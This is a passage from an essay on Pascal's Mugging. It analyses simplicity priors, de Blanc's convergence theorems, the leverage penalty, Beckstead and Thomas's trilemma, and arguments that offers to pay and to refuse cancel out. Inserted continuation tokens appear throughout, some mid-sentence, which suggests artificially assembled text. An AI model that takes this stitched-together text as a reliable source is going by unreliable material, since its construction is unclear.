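The calculation also shows that if the mean of *q* is infinite, the problem begins before any stranger speaks, because agreeing in advance to accept whatever the next stranger offers has infinite expected value. Pascal's knowledge of liars can shift this value between announcements, but it can't reduce the total. Hiller and Hasan's Mugger seems to recognize this when he tells the reader that anyone can imagine the next person they meet is secretly him, and give that person their wallet.

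### Simple descriptions of enormous numbers

Whether the mean of *q* is infinite depends on how Pascal forms his priors. It is infinite if he uses the formal version of Occam's razor that worried Yudkowsky.

A promise of 2^k happy days can be specified in about 2 × log₂ *k* bits for *k*, plus a fixed number of bits for the rest of the story, including the Seventh Dimension. Since each bit halves the prior, the probability of an honest offerer with this promise falls no faster than some constant divided by k². The promise therefore contributes at least that constant times 2^k/k² to the mean. The factor 2^k/k² is about 10 at *k* = 10 and about 10^26 at *k* = 100, and it keeps growing. The constant may be as tiny as Yudkowsky's decimal point followed by a Bible's worth of zeros, but if the Bible has a few million letters, a *k* in the tens of millions overcomes it. The Mugger's arrow notation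 has the same effect with far fewer symbols.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the number 3^^^^3 may well be simpler to specify than 1697, although it is surely easier to kill 1697 people. The prior depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs or how much memory it uses. Yudkowsky considered penalising time and memory as well, which would solve the problem, but he called it a hack and doubted that it was true. A universe that only roughly simulates one person's mind takes much less computation than one that runs on real quantum physics, so on such a prior he might have to conclude that the galaxies are little lights on a painted backdrop.

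The mathematician Peter de Blanc, with whom Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the mugging in 2006, proved a general result that doesn't involve muggers at all. The agent in de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, faces an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. It has tried finitely many inputs and seen the outputs. The theorem needs two assumptions:

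- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen, and there is a computable, positive lower bound on these probabilities.
- Its utility depends on the output, and the absolute value of that utility is never less than some computable function that is itself unbounded.

The sum that defines the agent's expected utility therefore does not converge for any input the agent has not yet tried. A bounded utility function always gives a convergent sum, so a *computable* utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

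The proof is a careful version of the Mugger's trick. If all programs are listed in order, *B(x)* is the largest output that any of the first *x* programs gives on the new input. Like the Busy Beaver numbers, which record the most that programs of a given size can do before they stop, *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then gives an output whose utility is at least as large as the record in absolute value. The hypothesis may have a tiny probability, but that probability has a computable lower bound. One divided by that bound is also computable, so *B* exceeds it infinitely often. Each time it does, probability times utility has an absolute value of at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge.

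Two years later, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended this to an agent that repeatedly acts on its environment and receives perceptions from it. The utility function applies to the infinite sequence of perceptions. De Blanc calls it "computably unbounded from above" if a program can compute, from a finite beginning of a sequence, a lower bound on the utility of every continuation, and if these lower bounds can be arbitrarily high. If the utility function has this property on the sequences that are still possible, and the prior meets the same sort of condition as before, the expected utility of any policy is undefined or plus infinity. If the function is computably unbounded from below, expected utility is undefined or minus infinity, and if it is computably unbounded in both directions, expected utility is undefined.

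These results hold after any finite amount of experience, so learning to distrust muggers doesn't avoid them. Pascal may have met a thousand muggers, all liars. Some hypotheses on which the first thousand lie and the next one pays fit his experience perfectly. Evidence that a hypothesis predicts with certainty never lowers its probability, so these hypotheses are at least as probable as before, and their payoffs still grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

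De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. One is to drop the assumption that utility depends on perceptions, an assumption he admits is like supposing that people care about their perception of their family and friends and not about the family and friends themselves. His theorem would then not apply, though expected utility might still fail to converge. Another is to use an uncomputable utility function. If the utility of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility, though it is hard to imagine wanting this. A third is to consider fewer hypotheses. He suggests the simplest may be to bound the utility function.

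### Whether a steep enough credence is ad hoc

Pascal could also insist, without appealing to simplicity, that his credence falls fast enough. When Hiller and Hasan have him try this, the Mugger accuses him of making it up as he goes along.

Their Pascal starts with a proportional rule. He puts the chance that the Mugger can deliver *x* days of bliss at

*1 / [10^6 × (x + 1,000)]*

which is about one in a billion for a single day. No promise, however large, is worth more than a millionth of a day to him. He also guesses that the Mugger will promise *x* days with probability 1/2^x, and finds that the offer as a whole is worth next to nothing. (About two billionths of a day, by my arithmetic; Hiller and Hasan make it one.)

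Then the Boss appears. If the Mugger was going to offer *x* days, she has arranged for 2^x others to promise the same, silently. The number of muggers cancels the 1/2^x, so each term of the sum now approaches a millionth of a day instead of shrinking to zero, and the sum no longer converges. Pascal protests that the story is crazy and gives it one chance in 1,000 quadrillion. The Mugger invites him to divide by that number, but the sum still doesn't converge.

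Pascal then replaces *x* with 2^x in his rule, and the sum converges again. The Mugger admits that Pascal can always save his wallet with more mathematics of this kind. But he asks what justifies the new function, apart from its giving the answer Pascal wants, when Pascal seemed happy with the old one a minute ago. Pascal confesses that he knows only that the function should stop the sum from diverging. He sums up his four options, all of them bad. If his credence has a floor above zero, he loses the wallet. If it falls only in proportion to the reward, he ends up with something like the St. Petersburg game. If it falls more steeply and he revises the function whenever the Boss thinks of something new, his choice is ad hoc. Refusing to name a function at all is also ad hoc.

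I think Pascal gives in too early. His first function made his credence fall as 1/*x*, which is much too slow once the Boss raises the stakes from *x* days to *x* × 2^x days. He could have kept the function and applied it to the total number of days. Every version of the Boss's offer would then still be worth less than a millionth of a day, and so would the average. His mistake was to give the story about the other muggers a fixed credence of one in 1,000 quadrillion, however many of them the Boss claimed to have. The same mistake lost him his wallet in Bostrom's dialogue.

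Still, the Mugger's question about motivation is a good one, and the model of honest offerers and liars answers only part of it. In the model, Pascal doesn't choose how steeply his credence falls. That depends on *h*, *q* and *r*, which are facts about people that he can get right or wrong. If the Mugger asks why Pascal trusts a promise of 20,000 livres so much less than one of 100, Pascal can answer that few people have 20,000 livres to give away and many would claim to.

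Pascal has no such knowledge about offers of quadrillions of happy days, because nobody has recorded what honest Operators of the Seventh Dimension offer. The upper tail of *q* is therefore guesswork, and it determines whether the mean is finite. I think the charge of being ad hoc is justified here.

Being nearly sure that *q* falls fast enough does not protect Pascal either. Suppose he is almost certain of the combination that worked, with *q* falling as N^-3, liars at N^-1.5 and *h* at one in a million, but allows one chance in a billion that *q* falls as N^-2 instead. His overall *q* is then a mixture of the two, and its mean is infinite because a billionth of infinity is still infinity. For large enough promises the N^-2 part dominates, and the offer is worth about √N × 10^-15 Utils. If he were certain of N^-2, he should hand over the wallet for a promise of a trillion Utils. His near-certainty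 of N^-3 only raises that threshold to 10^30 Utils, a number the Mugger can easily write down.

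## What evidence could make the promise credible

So far the Mugger has only talked, and a liar could say the same things just as easily. If he is honest, he can also agree to terms under which a liar would gain nothing, or do things that no liar could do.

### Terms that a liar would refuse

Pascal could ask to pay out of his winnings. The Mugger is promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days tomorrow for a wallet worth one happy day, so he could deliver one day fewer and let Pascal keep the wallet. If the Seventh Dimension needs livres, he can collect them when he delivers. Agreeing to this would deprive an honest Operator of 10 livres for at most a day, but it would leave a liar with nothing.

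Suppose 90% of honest offerers would agree, and 1% of liars would too, perhaps to keep Pascal talking. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.01 = 90 in favour of honesty, and refusal has a ratio of 0.1/0.99, or about 1/10. If honest people agree more often than liars do, they must refuse less often, so anyone who would count agreement in the Mugger's favour has to count refusal against him.

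On Bostrom's figures, a refusal cuts the value of the offer from 100 Utils to about 10, so Pascal should still hand over the wallet. He should keep it only if he thinks more than 99 in 100 honest offerers would have agreed, and the Mugger can overcome even that by promising more. A refusal looks more suspicious as the promise grows, because one day is a large part of ten days but a negligible part of 10^18. But if one honest offerer in a million would refuse on principle, a refusal can't cut Pascal's credence by more than a factor of a million, however large the promise.

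Part-payment in advance is a weaker test. A swindler who hopes to take 10 livres will gladly hand over 2 first if this works more than one time in five, and fraudulent investment schemes pay early returns for the same reason. A deposit works better, provided it is worth more than the wallet. If the Mugger leaves 12 livres with Pascal, running off with the wallet costs him 2 livres, and Pascal comes out ahead even if he never sees the man again. He no longer needs to believe the promise. (He may wonder why someone with 12 livres to spare is so keen to get 10.)

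These terms suit Bostrom's story because Pascal receives the reward. They suit Yudkowsky's less well because the people at stake are strangers in a simulation, so there is no reward to deduct the price from. In the version in *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013), the Mugger also has a reason to want the five dollars first, because he plans to show a video of the event at a decision theory conference. Refusing other terms would therefore be only weak evidence against his promise, and he offers a demonstration instead.

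### The leverage penalty

The agent who watches the demonstration has a leverage penalty, so his prior for being able to affect *N* people is roughly 1/N. Yudkowsky credits the reasoning to Hanson. Suppose at most ten people can be solely responsible for any event, and at most ten such events can settle any one person's fate. Then at most 100 people control each person's fate. In a population of *P*, there are at most 100 × *P* pairs of a person and someone who controls that person's fate. Anyone who controls the fates of *N* people accounts for *N* of these pairs, so there can be at most 100 × *P*/*N* such people. Someone picked at random has at most a 100/N chance of being one of them.

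In this argument, how fast Pascal's credence falls depends on how few positions of great influence there can be. When suspicion alone lowered his credence, the rate depended on how often liars name large numbers. The new argument doesn't depend on muggers or lies, so it gives Pascal a reason for a steep fall that he didn't invent to keep his money. It fits other people's lives better than Pascal's own happy days, but Yudkowsky says it also works for points in a causal network that contains no people, and each of Pascal's days might count as such a point.

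The penalty also changes who moves first. Baumann opens his reply to Bostrom with simple games. In one, you name a number *n*, your opponent then names *m*, and he wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. Few people would play it if they had to go first. Bostrom's Pascal went first, but with a leverage penalty he can wait for the Mugger's number and divide his probability by it.

Dividing the promise's probability by *N*, the number of lives at stake, isn't quite enough. A 1/*N* chance of saving *N* lives still amounts to one expected life, which is a bargain at five dollars. Yudkowsky imagines the agent haggling by offering a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives. The agent thinks this smaller promise is 500 times more likely to be true, so he still expects to save one life. Every possible *N* also adds one expected life, so the total across all *N* is infinite.

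Yudkowsky therefore keeps the usual penalty for complexity as well. If a promise takes *k* bits to describe, it contributes *N* × 1/*N* × 2^-k, or 2^-k. The size of the promise cancels out, and he expects the whole sum to converge. This would give Pascal the finite mean he needed for suspicion to work.

### A hole in the sky

In the story, the Mugger offers to save a googolplex (10^(10^100)) people, and the agent puts the chance of this at about one in a googolplex. The Mugger's shabby clothes then turn into black robes with galaxies in them. A gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky and shows him sitting at a keyboard, next to the button that would save everyone, and people in the next street scream. The agent still refuses because the agent would need about a googol (10^100) bits of evidence, more than any human experience contains.

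A promise of 10^100 lives is easier to work with. The prior is then about 10^-100, ignoring the factor of 100 and any penalty for complexity. If the promise is true, the probability of the sight is at most 1. If it is false, the agent might still see the same thing because of a trick or a hallucination. Let the chance of that be 10^-9. The likelihood ratio is then at most 10^9, so the sight multiplies the odds by at most that much and leaves the agent with a credence of at most about 10^-91.

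| Chance of the same sight if the promise is false | Most it can multiply the odds by | Credence afterwards, at most | Expected lives saved by paying, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^-3 | 10^3 | 10^-97 | 1,000 |
| 10^-9 | 10^9 | 10^-91 | a billion |
| 10^-24 | 10^24 | 10^-76 | 10^24 |
| 10^-100 | 10^100 | about 1/2 | about 5 × 10^99 |

Yudkowsky gets the billion-to-one figure in the first column by asking how likely the agent would have thought such a sight when he woke up that morning. But by the time the sky opens, a man has already asked for money and claimed cosmic powers, and anyone planning that sort of fraud has a motive to prepare a spectacle. If one in a million such frauds could stage this one, the sight multiplies the odds that the man is telling the truth by at most a million.

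More wonders help only if they can't all have the same false cause. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, which deals with estimates of how much good a charity does, points out that several independent observations can establish a high estimate despite a low prior. Twelve independent wonders that each multiplied the odds by 10^9 would overcome a prior of 10^-100. The Mugger offers more wonders, including moving the planets and waiting for observatories to confirm it. But if the person he is trying to persuade is hallucinating, that person could hallucinate the confirmation too. If there is one chance in 10^24 that the person has a delusion that would supply every wonder he asks for, no number of wonders can multiply the odds by more than 10^24.

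The cap is so low because a deceiver puts all his effort into the one claim he wants you to believe. Anyone who watches a hundred coin tosses rightly comes to believe in a sequence that had a chance of about one in 10^30, because mistakes in reading coins, like the careless newspaper clerk's, are spread over many possible results.

The last column of the table shows that an agent who multiplies the payoff by its probability should pay, even though he is almost perfectly certain that the Mugger is lying. In a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote, such an agent says that God couldn't find the probability with an electron microscope, but he hands over the five dollars because a billion-to-one likelihood ratio makes the expected gain at least a billion lives. He would value the deal exactly the same if the Mugger had promised vastly more lives with the same evidence.

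So under the penalty, the Mugger gains a lot by offering better evidence but nothing by naming a bigger number, which is surely how it should be. Yudkowsky still calls the reasoning "a bit suspicious" and says it makes him nervous. His discomfort is understandable, since this agent pays for a promise that he says he has no real hope of seeing fulfilled.

### If you would believe it afterwards

In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) imagines that the Mugger pulls you through a portal, and that over the next few days you share his adventures as he saves 10^10^10^10 lives, as he promised. Kokotajlo argues that if you would end up believing the Mugger, rather than thinking you were hallucinating, then you never gave his claim a probability as low as one in 10^10^10^10, because no possible experience could have raised a probability that low enough for you to believe him.

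If an experience can multiply the odds of the mugger's claim by at most 10^9, Pascal can come to believe it, at odds of at least 1 to 1, only if his odds beforehand were at least 10^-9. But then the promise of 10^100 lives was already worth at least 10^91 expected lives before the mugger had shown him anything. So Pascal apparently has to either disbelieve what he sees or pay the mugger before seeing any evidence.

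Believing the Mugger means accepting both that he has extraordinary powers and that he can and will save 10^100 people. Pascal can give the first claim a prior of 10^-9 and the second a probability of 10^-91 if the first is true, so the prior for both is 10^-100. When the sky opens, he comes to think it about as likely as not that the man has powers. His credence in the promise is still only about 10^-91, because a being who had the power to open the sky but was lying about the number would have opened it too. Even the days of adventure wouldn't help much, since someone who counted one rescued person per second for the age of the universe wouldn't reach 10^18.

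The agent in the alley takes this position. He says he can believe in the Mugger's powers, but not that anyone will save a googolplex people for his five dollars. That sounds less foolish once the two claims are separated, though he still has to explain why he ignores the last column of the table.

Yudkowsky's own answer is to refuse before the demonstration but, if the sky really opened, to hand over the money, listen carefully, and reconsider how he had arrived at such a low prior. When the Mugger then asks him to imagine the sky opening, and to infer from his imagined reaction that his present credence can't be so low, he refuses again. He admits that this is logically incoherent and blames limited computing power. Someone who accepts a set of axioms may give a theorem a probability of 50%, then see a lemma that makes the proof obvious and give the theorem and the lemma together 90%. No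 coherent set of probabilities allows that, but reacting to the lemma this way is not a mistake. Likewise, Yudkowsky says, if you give something a prior of 10^-100 and then meet evidence of 10^10 to 1 in its favour, you should suspect both the prior and the evidence rather than settle on 10^-90.

That is good advice for someone who has already seen the hole in the sky, but it works less well against the Mugger's question, which is about what Pascal should believe now. If Pascal can foresee that a certain sight would convince him that his prior was wrong, he has some reason to doubt it today. Yudkowsky replies that this doubt can't raise the probability of every claim somebody might make, because the probabilities would then add up to more than 1. That is true, but it only stops Pascal from assigning too high a probability to every promise the Mugger could make, and he could still do so for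 this one.

### What the display costs the Mugger

One of Yudkowsky's critics also refuses before the sky opens and pays afterwards, although he thinks that even then he is probably dreaming, hypnotised or mad. He changes his answer mainly because the Mugger's incentives have changed, rather than the odds. Before the display, the Mugger could profit from lying, and so could anyone else who learned that this victim pays people who claim enormous numbers. Afterwards, the five dollars can't be the motive, because the display must have cost more than that and someone who can open the sky has easier ways to get money.

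On this view, the hole in the sky works like the deposit of 12 livres. It makes lying to steal five dollars pointless, but it doesn't prove that the being will keep its promise. The critic accepts that the being might be lying for some other reason, such as a bet with another of its kind, but pays anyway because the price is so small.

He calls the leverage penalty a "crude hack". People took their utilities as fixed and didn't want to pay, so they had to adjust the probabilities to get the answer they wanted. He would prefer a decision rule that treats 3^^^3 and 3^^^^3 alike when the only evidence for either number is that somebody said it. The size should count when people can check the figures. It makes sense to care much more about saving 20,000 birds than 2,000, but not if the only basis for the larger number is that a leaflet's designer chose it.

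A commenter objected that encouraging swindlers does only a few dollars of harm here and there. Without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex people outweighs that harm. The critic answered, in part, that before he meets any mugger, his probability of meeting a genuine one is low enough to offset those stakes. That seems to bring back the penalty he wanted to avoid.

### Priors that nothing could overturn

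A few days after the Mugger leaves, a physicist colleague tells Yudkowsky's agent that she has found simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He works out that, if they are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people. Everyone alive now could then affect a googolplex lives by helping to cause or prevent human extinction, so he tells her that the equations must be wrong.

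This case is more damaging than the one in the alley because nobody is after the agent's money. Distrust of the Mugger is no reason to reject the equations, but the leverage penalty applies to them as well as to the Mugger's promise. Critics call a prior dogmatic if no possible observation could overcome it, and a prior of one in a googolplex is practically the same as zero.

Evidence can overcome the penalty when the numbers are smaller. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, and Yudkowsky very loosely estimates that 10^80 centuries of future life might depend on them. On his figures, the prior probability of being in such a position is about 10^-68, which takes around 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around the room provides that evidence, because hardly anyone in the long history of such a universe would see a room on early Earth. Under the penalty, you can believe that you have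 great influence if your experiences are correspondingly rare. They can't be rare enough when 3^^^3 people are at stake, since far more people would hallucinate those experiences than would truly have them.

Some people defend dogmatic priors. One defender admits that they look like motivated reasoning, because he would be rejecting a claim to avoid what it would commit him to doing, when beliefs ought to come before decisions. But he thinks Occam's razor has no better support. If a coin has landed heads 99 times, and you began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50%. To learn anything from the coin, you must start by favouring simple patterns, and using experience to justify that would be circular. He suggests that people accept the razor because they couldn't make decisions otherwise, so they can accept a dogmatic prior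 too.

The comparison has a weak point, because Occam's razor lets people learn from evidence, whereas a dogmatic prior prevents them from learning about one class of claims. One objector imagined waking up in what looks like the biblical Heaven and living there for thousands of years. Someone who had started by giving infinite rewards a probability of zero would still have to be certain that this life would end. The defender found this a persuasive argument against using zero, though he still thought such probabilities described how he would act rather than what he believed.

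He also points out that the dogmatist can still act on a small chance if someone gives him a good reason to think it is real. The dogmatist rejects only the argument that he should act because he can't rule something out and the stakes are enormous, which is the only argument Bostrom's Mugger has.

Another defence tries to base the prior on experience. Most of a person's actions have modest effects, so he might expect their value to follow a bell curve centred on zero. This prior penalises large payoffs far more than a leverage penalty does. The chance of a result 100 standard deviations above the average is less than one in 10^2,000, whereas 1/N for N = 100 is only one in 100. A lifetime of ordinary decisions is also probably poor evidence about visitors from another dimension.

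### A trilemma with the probabilities given

The defender turns to dogmatism partly because of a result in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). In its example, God gives a dying man a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the man holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

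Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is *reckless*. For any sure payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, some finite payoff is so large that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the sure thing.
- It is *timid*. In some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
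- It is *non-transitive*. A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof has the same structure as the devil's trades. If a theory is not timid, a large enough payoff can always make up for a slightly lower probability, so a chain of improvements leads from the sure thing to a gamble with as small a chance of paying off as you like. If "better than" is transitive, that last gamble is better than the sure thing, and the theory is reckless. For someone who maximises expected value, being reckless means placing no upper limit on the value of finite payoffs.

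Pascal can be reckless in this sense and still refuse every promise the Mugger makes if his credence depends on the payoff, as it does under a leverage penalty. The definition of recklessness fixes the probability before a large enough payoff is chosen, and Bostrom's Mugger works in that order too.

The proof also gives him no reason to adopt such a credence, since Beckstead and Thomas take the probabilities as given. They mention that worries about being tricked or hallucinating may distort people's intuitions about such gambles. They also show, with some weak further assumptions, that a reckless theory must prefer any positive chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff. A dogmatist could avoid this result by giving infinite payoffs a probability of zero. Beckstead and Thomas remark that it seems hard to claim that our actions have "exactly zero effect" on the chance of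 an infinite payoff, but this is a judgement about the world and not part of the proof.

Dogmatism doesn't help with the devil's tickets. Someone who applies a leverage penalty might doubt that the tickets work as often as the devil says, but the example stipulates that they do. Doubting this changes the example, and the doubter would still have to say at which trade to stop.

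## Whether the offer gives any reason to pay rather than refuse

The calculation that gave 99 Utils leaves out anything Pascal might gain by refusing. But if he admits that a visitor from the Seventh Dimension might give him quadrillions of happy days for paying, he can hardly rule out getting them for refusing, or for no reason at all.

Let *a* be the chance that Pascal receives *N* happy days if he pays, and *b* the chance that he receives them if he refuses. Paying is better only if

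*(a − b) × N > w*

where *w* is the wallet's worth. On Bostrom's figures *a* is 10^-16, *N* is 10^18 and *w* is 1, so *a* has to exceed *b* by more than 10^-18. If *b* is more than 99% of *a*, Pascal should keep his wallet, and he can do so without disputing the Mugger's value for *a*. (With a threat, what matters is the chance of the harm if he refuses minus the chance of it if he pays.)

### Bad news that favours paying

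Suspicion helps Pascal only if it narrows the gap between *a* and *b*, but a suspicious request can widen it. Suppose Pascal passes a stranger in the street and thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the stranger has magical powers. If he has them, there is a 1 in 10 chance that he will give Pascal 10,000 happy days, whether or not Pascal hands him a wallet unprompted.

The stranger then asks for the wallet and promises 10,000 happy days in return. Pascal finds this suspicious and lowers his credence that the man has the powers to one in 1,000. But if the man does have them, Pascal now thinks he is 80% likely to reward payment and still only 10% likely to reward refusal.

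| | Credence in the powers | Chance of the reward if Pascal pays | Chance if he refuses | Expected gain from paying, before subtracting the wallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the request | 1 in 100 | 10 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 0 Utils |
| After the request | 1 in 1,000 | 8 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 Utils |

The request lowers Pascal's chance of the reward whether he pays or refuses, but it also gives him a reason to pay. Handing over his wallet would have been pointless before the request, whereas now he would gain 7 expected Utils by giving up one.

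So even if Hiller and Hasan are right in their footnote that the request is evidence against the mugger's powers, Pascal may still have to pay. They also need to show that refusing is as promising as paying, and most of the second half of their dialogue is about this.

### Many muggers in one alley

When the Stranger from the shadows suggests that one of the Mugger's friends might reward Pascal for refusing, the Mugger calls this outlandish. Pascal points out that they have been refusing to give zero probability to anything possible, so the Stranger asks the Mugger for the odds, or at least a lower limit on them. The Mugger can't give either and complains that there are too many possibilities to think of, much as Pascal did when the Mugger asked him for odds.

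Pascal then works out how the Mugger tricked him. He calls a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" when his decision takes account of it, either individually or as one of a large series to which he has assigned probabilities. The Mugger made a remote reward for paying salient and left the remote rewards for refusing out of the calculation. Hiller and Hasan call this a "many muggers" response. For each remote reward that Pascal might get by paying, there is another, just as large and just as likely, that he might get by refusing. If he cancels these rewards in pairs, the only remaining difference is that he loses his wallet by paying.

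Pascal's first attempt at this argument fails because he suggests that all stories that break the laws of nature have about the same tiny probability. A story that needs two independent miracles must be less likely than a story that needs only one of them. The Stranger's version allows the probabilities to vary, as long as each outcome of paying has an equal counterpart among the outcomes of refusing. For example, if Pascal gives up the wallet, it might grow wings and land in the Mugger's sink. That is less likely if he keeps it, but then it might land in his own sink, and for all anyone can tell this is just as likely as its landing in the Mugger's sink if he pays.

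Unlike a rule of ignoring small probabilities, this reasoning lets Pascal act on them when no opposite possibilities cancel them. He still worries about the slight harm his car's emissions may do, because driving is more likely to make the world worse than better. The Mugger then gives an example in which he might knock Pascal out at any of countless instants, each with a tiny probability, and Pascal steps back. Stepping back lowers the chance of a blow at every instant, so nothing cancels these possibilities either.

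If the pairing is exact, the argument is very strong, because paying and refusing offer the same chance of every remote reward, and refusing also lets Pascal keep his wallet. He doesn't need to add anything up, so the argument would hold even if his expected utilities failed to converge, as de Blanc proved happens for many agents with unbounded utility. But the Stranger sometimes makes a looser claim, that the remote rewards on each side have the same *total* expected value, and those totals may not exist if the expected utilities don't converge.

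The Stranger also accepts that if the two sides are unequal, "maybe he should take your offer." He thinks they are equal from Pascal's position, since Pascal has no reason to expect more from one than the other. The Mugger answers that he is standing there and has given his word, while the generous friends are idle speculation. Pascal replies that he has a low opinion of the Mugger's honesty.

That reply is too quick, because Pascal can think the Mugger very dishonest and still think him slightly more likely to reward payment than a silent friend is to reward refusal. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post remarked that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might, for all he knew, cause countless deaths in some world outside the simulation. He types them anyway, because nothing links those keys to deaths any more than to rescues. But the Mugger has claimed a link between handing over the wallet and getting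 a reward. If he had previously made dozens of small promises and kept every one, hardly anyone would say that his word left payment and refusal equally likely to be rewarded.

Salience explains why Pascal overlooked the rewards for refusing, but it doesn't show that those rewards are as likely as the rewards for paying. To judge whether they are, he has to compare the evidence for each.

### Many gods and exact cancellation

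This argument is modeled on the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?*, a post on the blog where the mugging first appeared, describes the objection as imagining the opposite case. You might suffer for eternity if and only if you don't follow Christianity, but you might instead suffer for eternity if and only if you do, so the possibilities supposedly cancel.

Yudkowsky accepts this reply to the Wager because its stakes are infinite, and infinities are "all the same size." If one heaven has a chance of one in a million and its rival a chance of one in a billion, multiplying either chance by infinity gives infinity, so both have the same expected value even though one is a thousand times more likely.

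Not everyone accepts this, and a person who had to choose might well prefer the more likely heaven. Duncan observes in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that perhaps most people consider the objection decisive, but he argues against what he calls its ambitious version.

With finite stakes the difference doesn't disappear. Suppose *a* is 10^-16 and *b* is smaller by one part in a billion, so that *a* − *b* is 10^-25. For a promise of 10^18 days, this advantage is worth a ten-millionth of a Util, and Pascal should keep his wallet. For a promise of 10^26 days it is worth 10 Utils, and he should pay. If the Mugger can name any number, he can name one large enough that Pascal should pay, even though *a* and *b* are nearly equal.

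Yudkowsky argued this point in a comment on *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging* (Pentashagon, 2013), a blog post about a mugger who offers to run a computer program and provide one unit of utility for every bit it prints. He saw no reason why opposite hypotheses about vast stakes should cancel exactly, and keep cancelling exactly no matter what small pieces of evidence the agent comes across. He thought that making cancellation an axiom would produce badly calibrated probabilities.

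Under a simplicity prior, the difference in probability between a hypothesis and its reverse might not be small. If "reward him unless he pays" takes one bit more to specify than "reward him if he pays", it is half as likely. Whether the two are equally complex depends on the programs and the language they are written in, though some commenters assumed that they are.

Still, this reply shows only that Pascal can't assume the difference is zero, not that it favours the Mugger. If *b* is larger than *a*, naming a bigger number gives Pascal a stronger reason to refuse.

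### The evil tempter

A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* gives one reason to think that the difference might favour refusing. The Mugger's offer draws attention to the hypothesis that he is telling the truth, but Bayes' rule also requires Pascal to raise his credence in other unlikely hypotheses that would explain the offer, such as that the Mugger is an evil tempter. The commenter saw no reason to think that the offer favours any of them enough to matter.

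We can work out the effect with invented figures. Suppose an honest Operator gives 10^18 happy days to people who pay him, a tempter inflicts 10^18 days of suffering on people who pay him, and a being who tests generosity inflicts the same suffering on people who refuse. Suppose also that a day of suffering is as bad as a happy day is good and, as before, that one ordinary person in 10,000 would make the offer.

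| Who the stranger might be | Credence before the offer | Chance that he would make it | Credence after the offer | Effect on the case for paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest Operator | 10^-12 | 10^-6 | 10^-14 | +10,000 Utils |
| Evil tempter | 10^-13 | 10^-4 | 10^-13 | −100,000 Utils |
| Tester of generosity | 10^-14 | 10^-3 | 10^-13 | +100,000 Utils |

Pascal at first thinks an Operator is ten times more likely than a tempter. After the offer he thinks the opposite, because tempters tempt people, while an Operator has little use for a wallet. If these were the only candidates, he should refuse, since paying would lose him 90,000 expected Utils. If he also considers the tester, paying is again better than refusing, by 10,000 expected Utils.

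Pascal has no evidence in the alley about whether testers outnumber tempters. As the example shows, an argument for refusing has to establish that beings who punish payment or reward refusal would make such offers often enough to outweigh the others, not just that such a being is conceivable.

Perhaps Pascal should ignore all of these characters. *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post from 2010, suggests that an agent's utility function should apply to low-level descriptions of the world, which don't refer to what muggers say. Somebody's talk of "3^^^^3 units of disutility" would then usually be far too little evidence to make a catastrophe of that size worth considering. Ignoring such talk is a sensible policy for a person with limited time, and it treats tempters and Operators alike. But an agent who calculates everything still has to multiply the leftover difference by *N*.

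### When paying is supposed to cause the harm

Competition between muggers gives Pascal a reason to find enormous threats less credible, since the speaker has probably chosen the number to outbid his rivals. One proponent of this argument also claims that if the threat is large enough, paying becomes more likely than refusing to cause the harm. If that were right, then beyond some point, each increase in the threat would give Pascal more reason to keep his money.

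The argument is that a speaker who is almost certainly just trying to name the biggest number makes his claim less believable than if nobody had made it, which lowers the chance that refusing causes the harm to below the chance that paying does. A commenter restated this as the claim that both probabilities shrink as the threat grows, but the chance that paying triggers the harm shrinks more slowly. The proponent agreed with this restatement.

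The order changes only if something lowers one chance more than the other. Suppose two kinds of being could kill 3^^^^3 people. Honest threateners kill if Pascal refuses, and perverse ones kill if he pays. He starts with a credence of 10^-12 in each. One in a million honest threateners would make this demand, but only one in ten million perverse ones would, since most beings who want to kill if he pays would have no reason to say they will kill if he refuses.

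| Share of powerless people who make the threat | Credence that refusing triggers the harm | Credence that paying triggers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^-14 | 10^-15 |
| 1 in 10 | 10^-17 | 10^-18 |

More frauds would lower both credences, but refusing would still be ten times more likely than paying to trigger the harm. Frauds don't affect that ratio because they can't kill anybody, whether the target pays or refuses. The ratio depends only on how common the two kinds of powerful being are and how often each would make this threat.

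The claim therefore holds only if perverse beings make the largest threats more often than honest ones do. They might, because a cruel joker who means to kill if Pascal pays would want the most frightening number he could think of, whereas an honest threatener might be limited to the number he can really kill. But this is speculation about jokers with cosmic powers, and competition between ordinary swindlers is no evidence for it.

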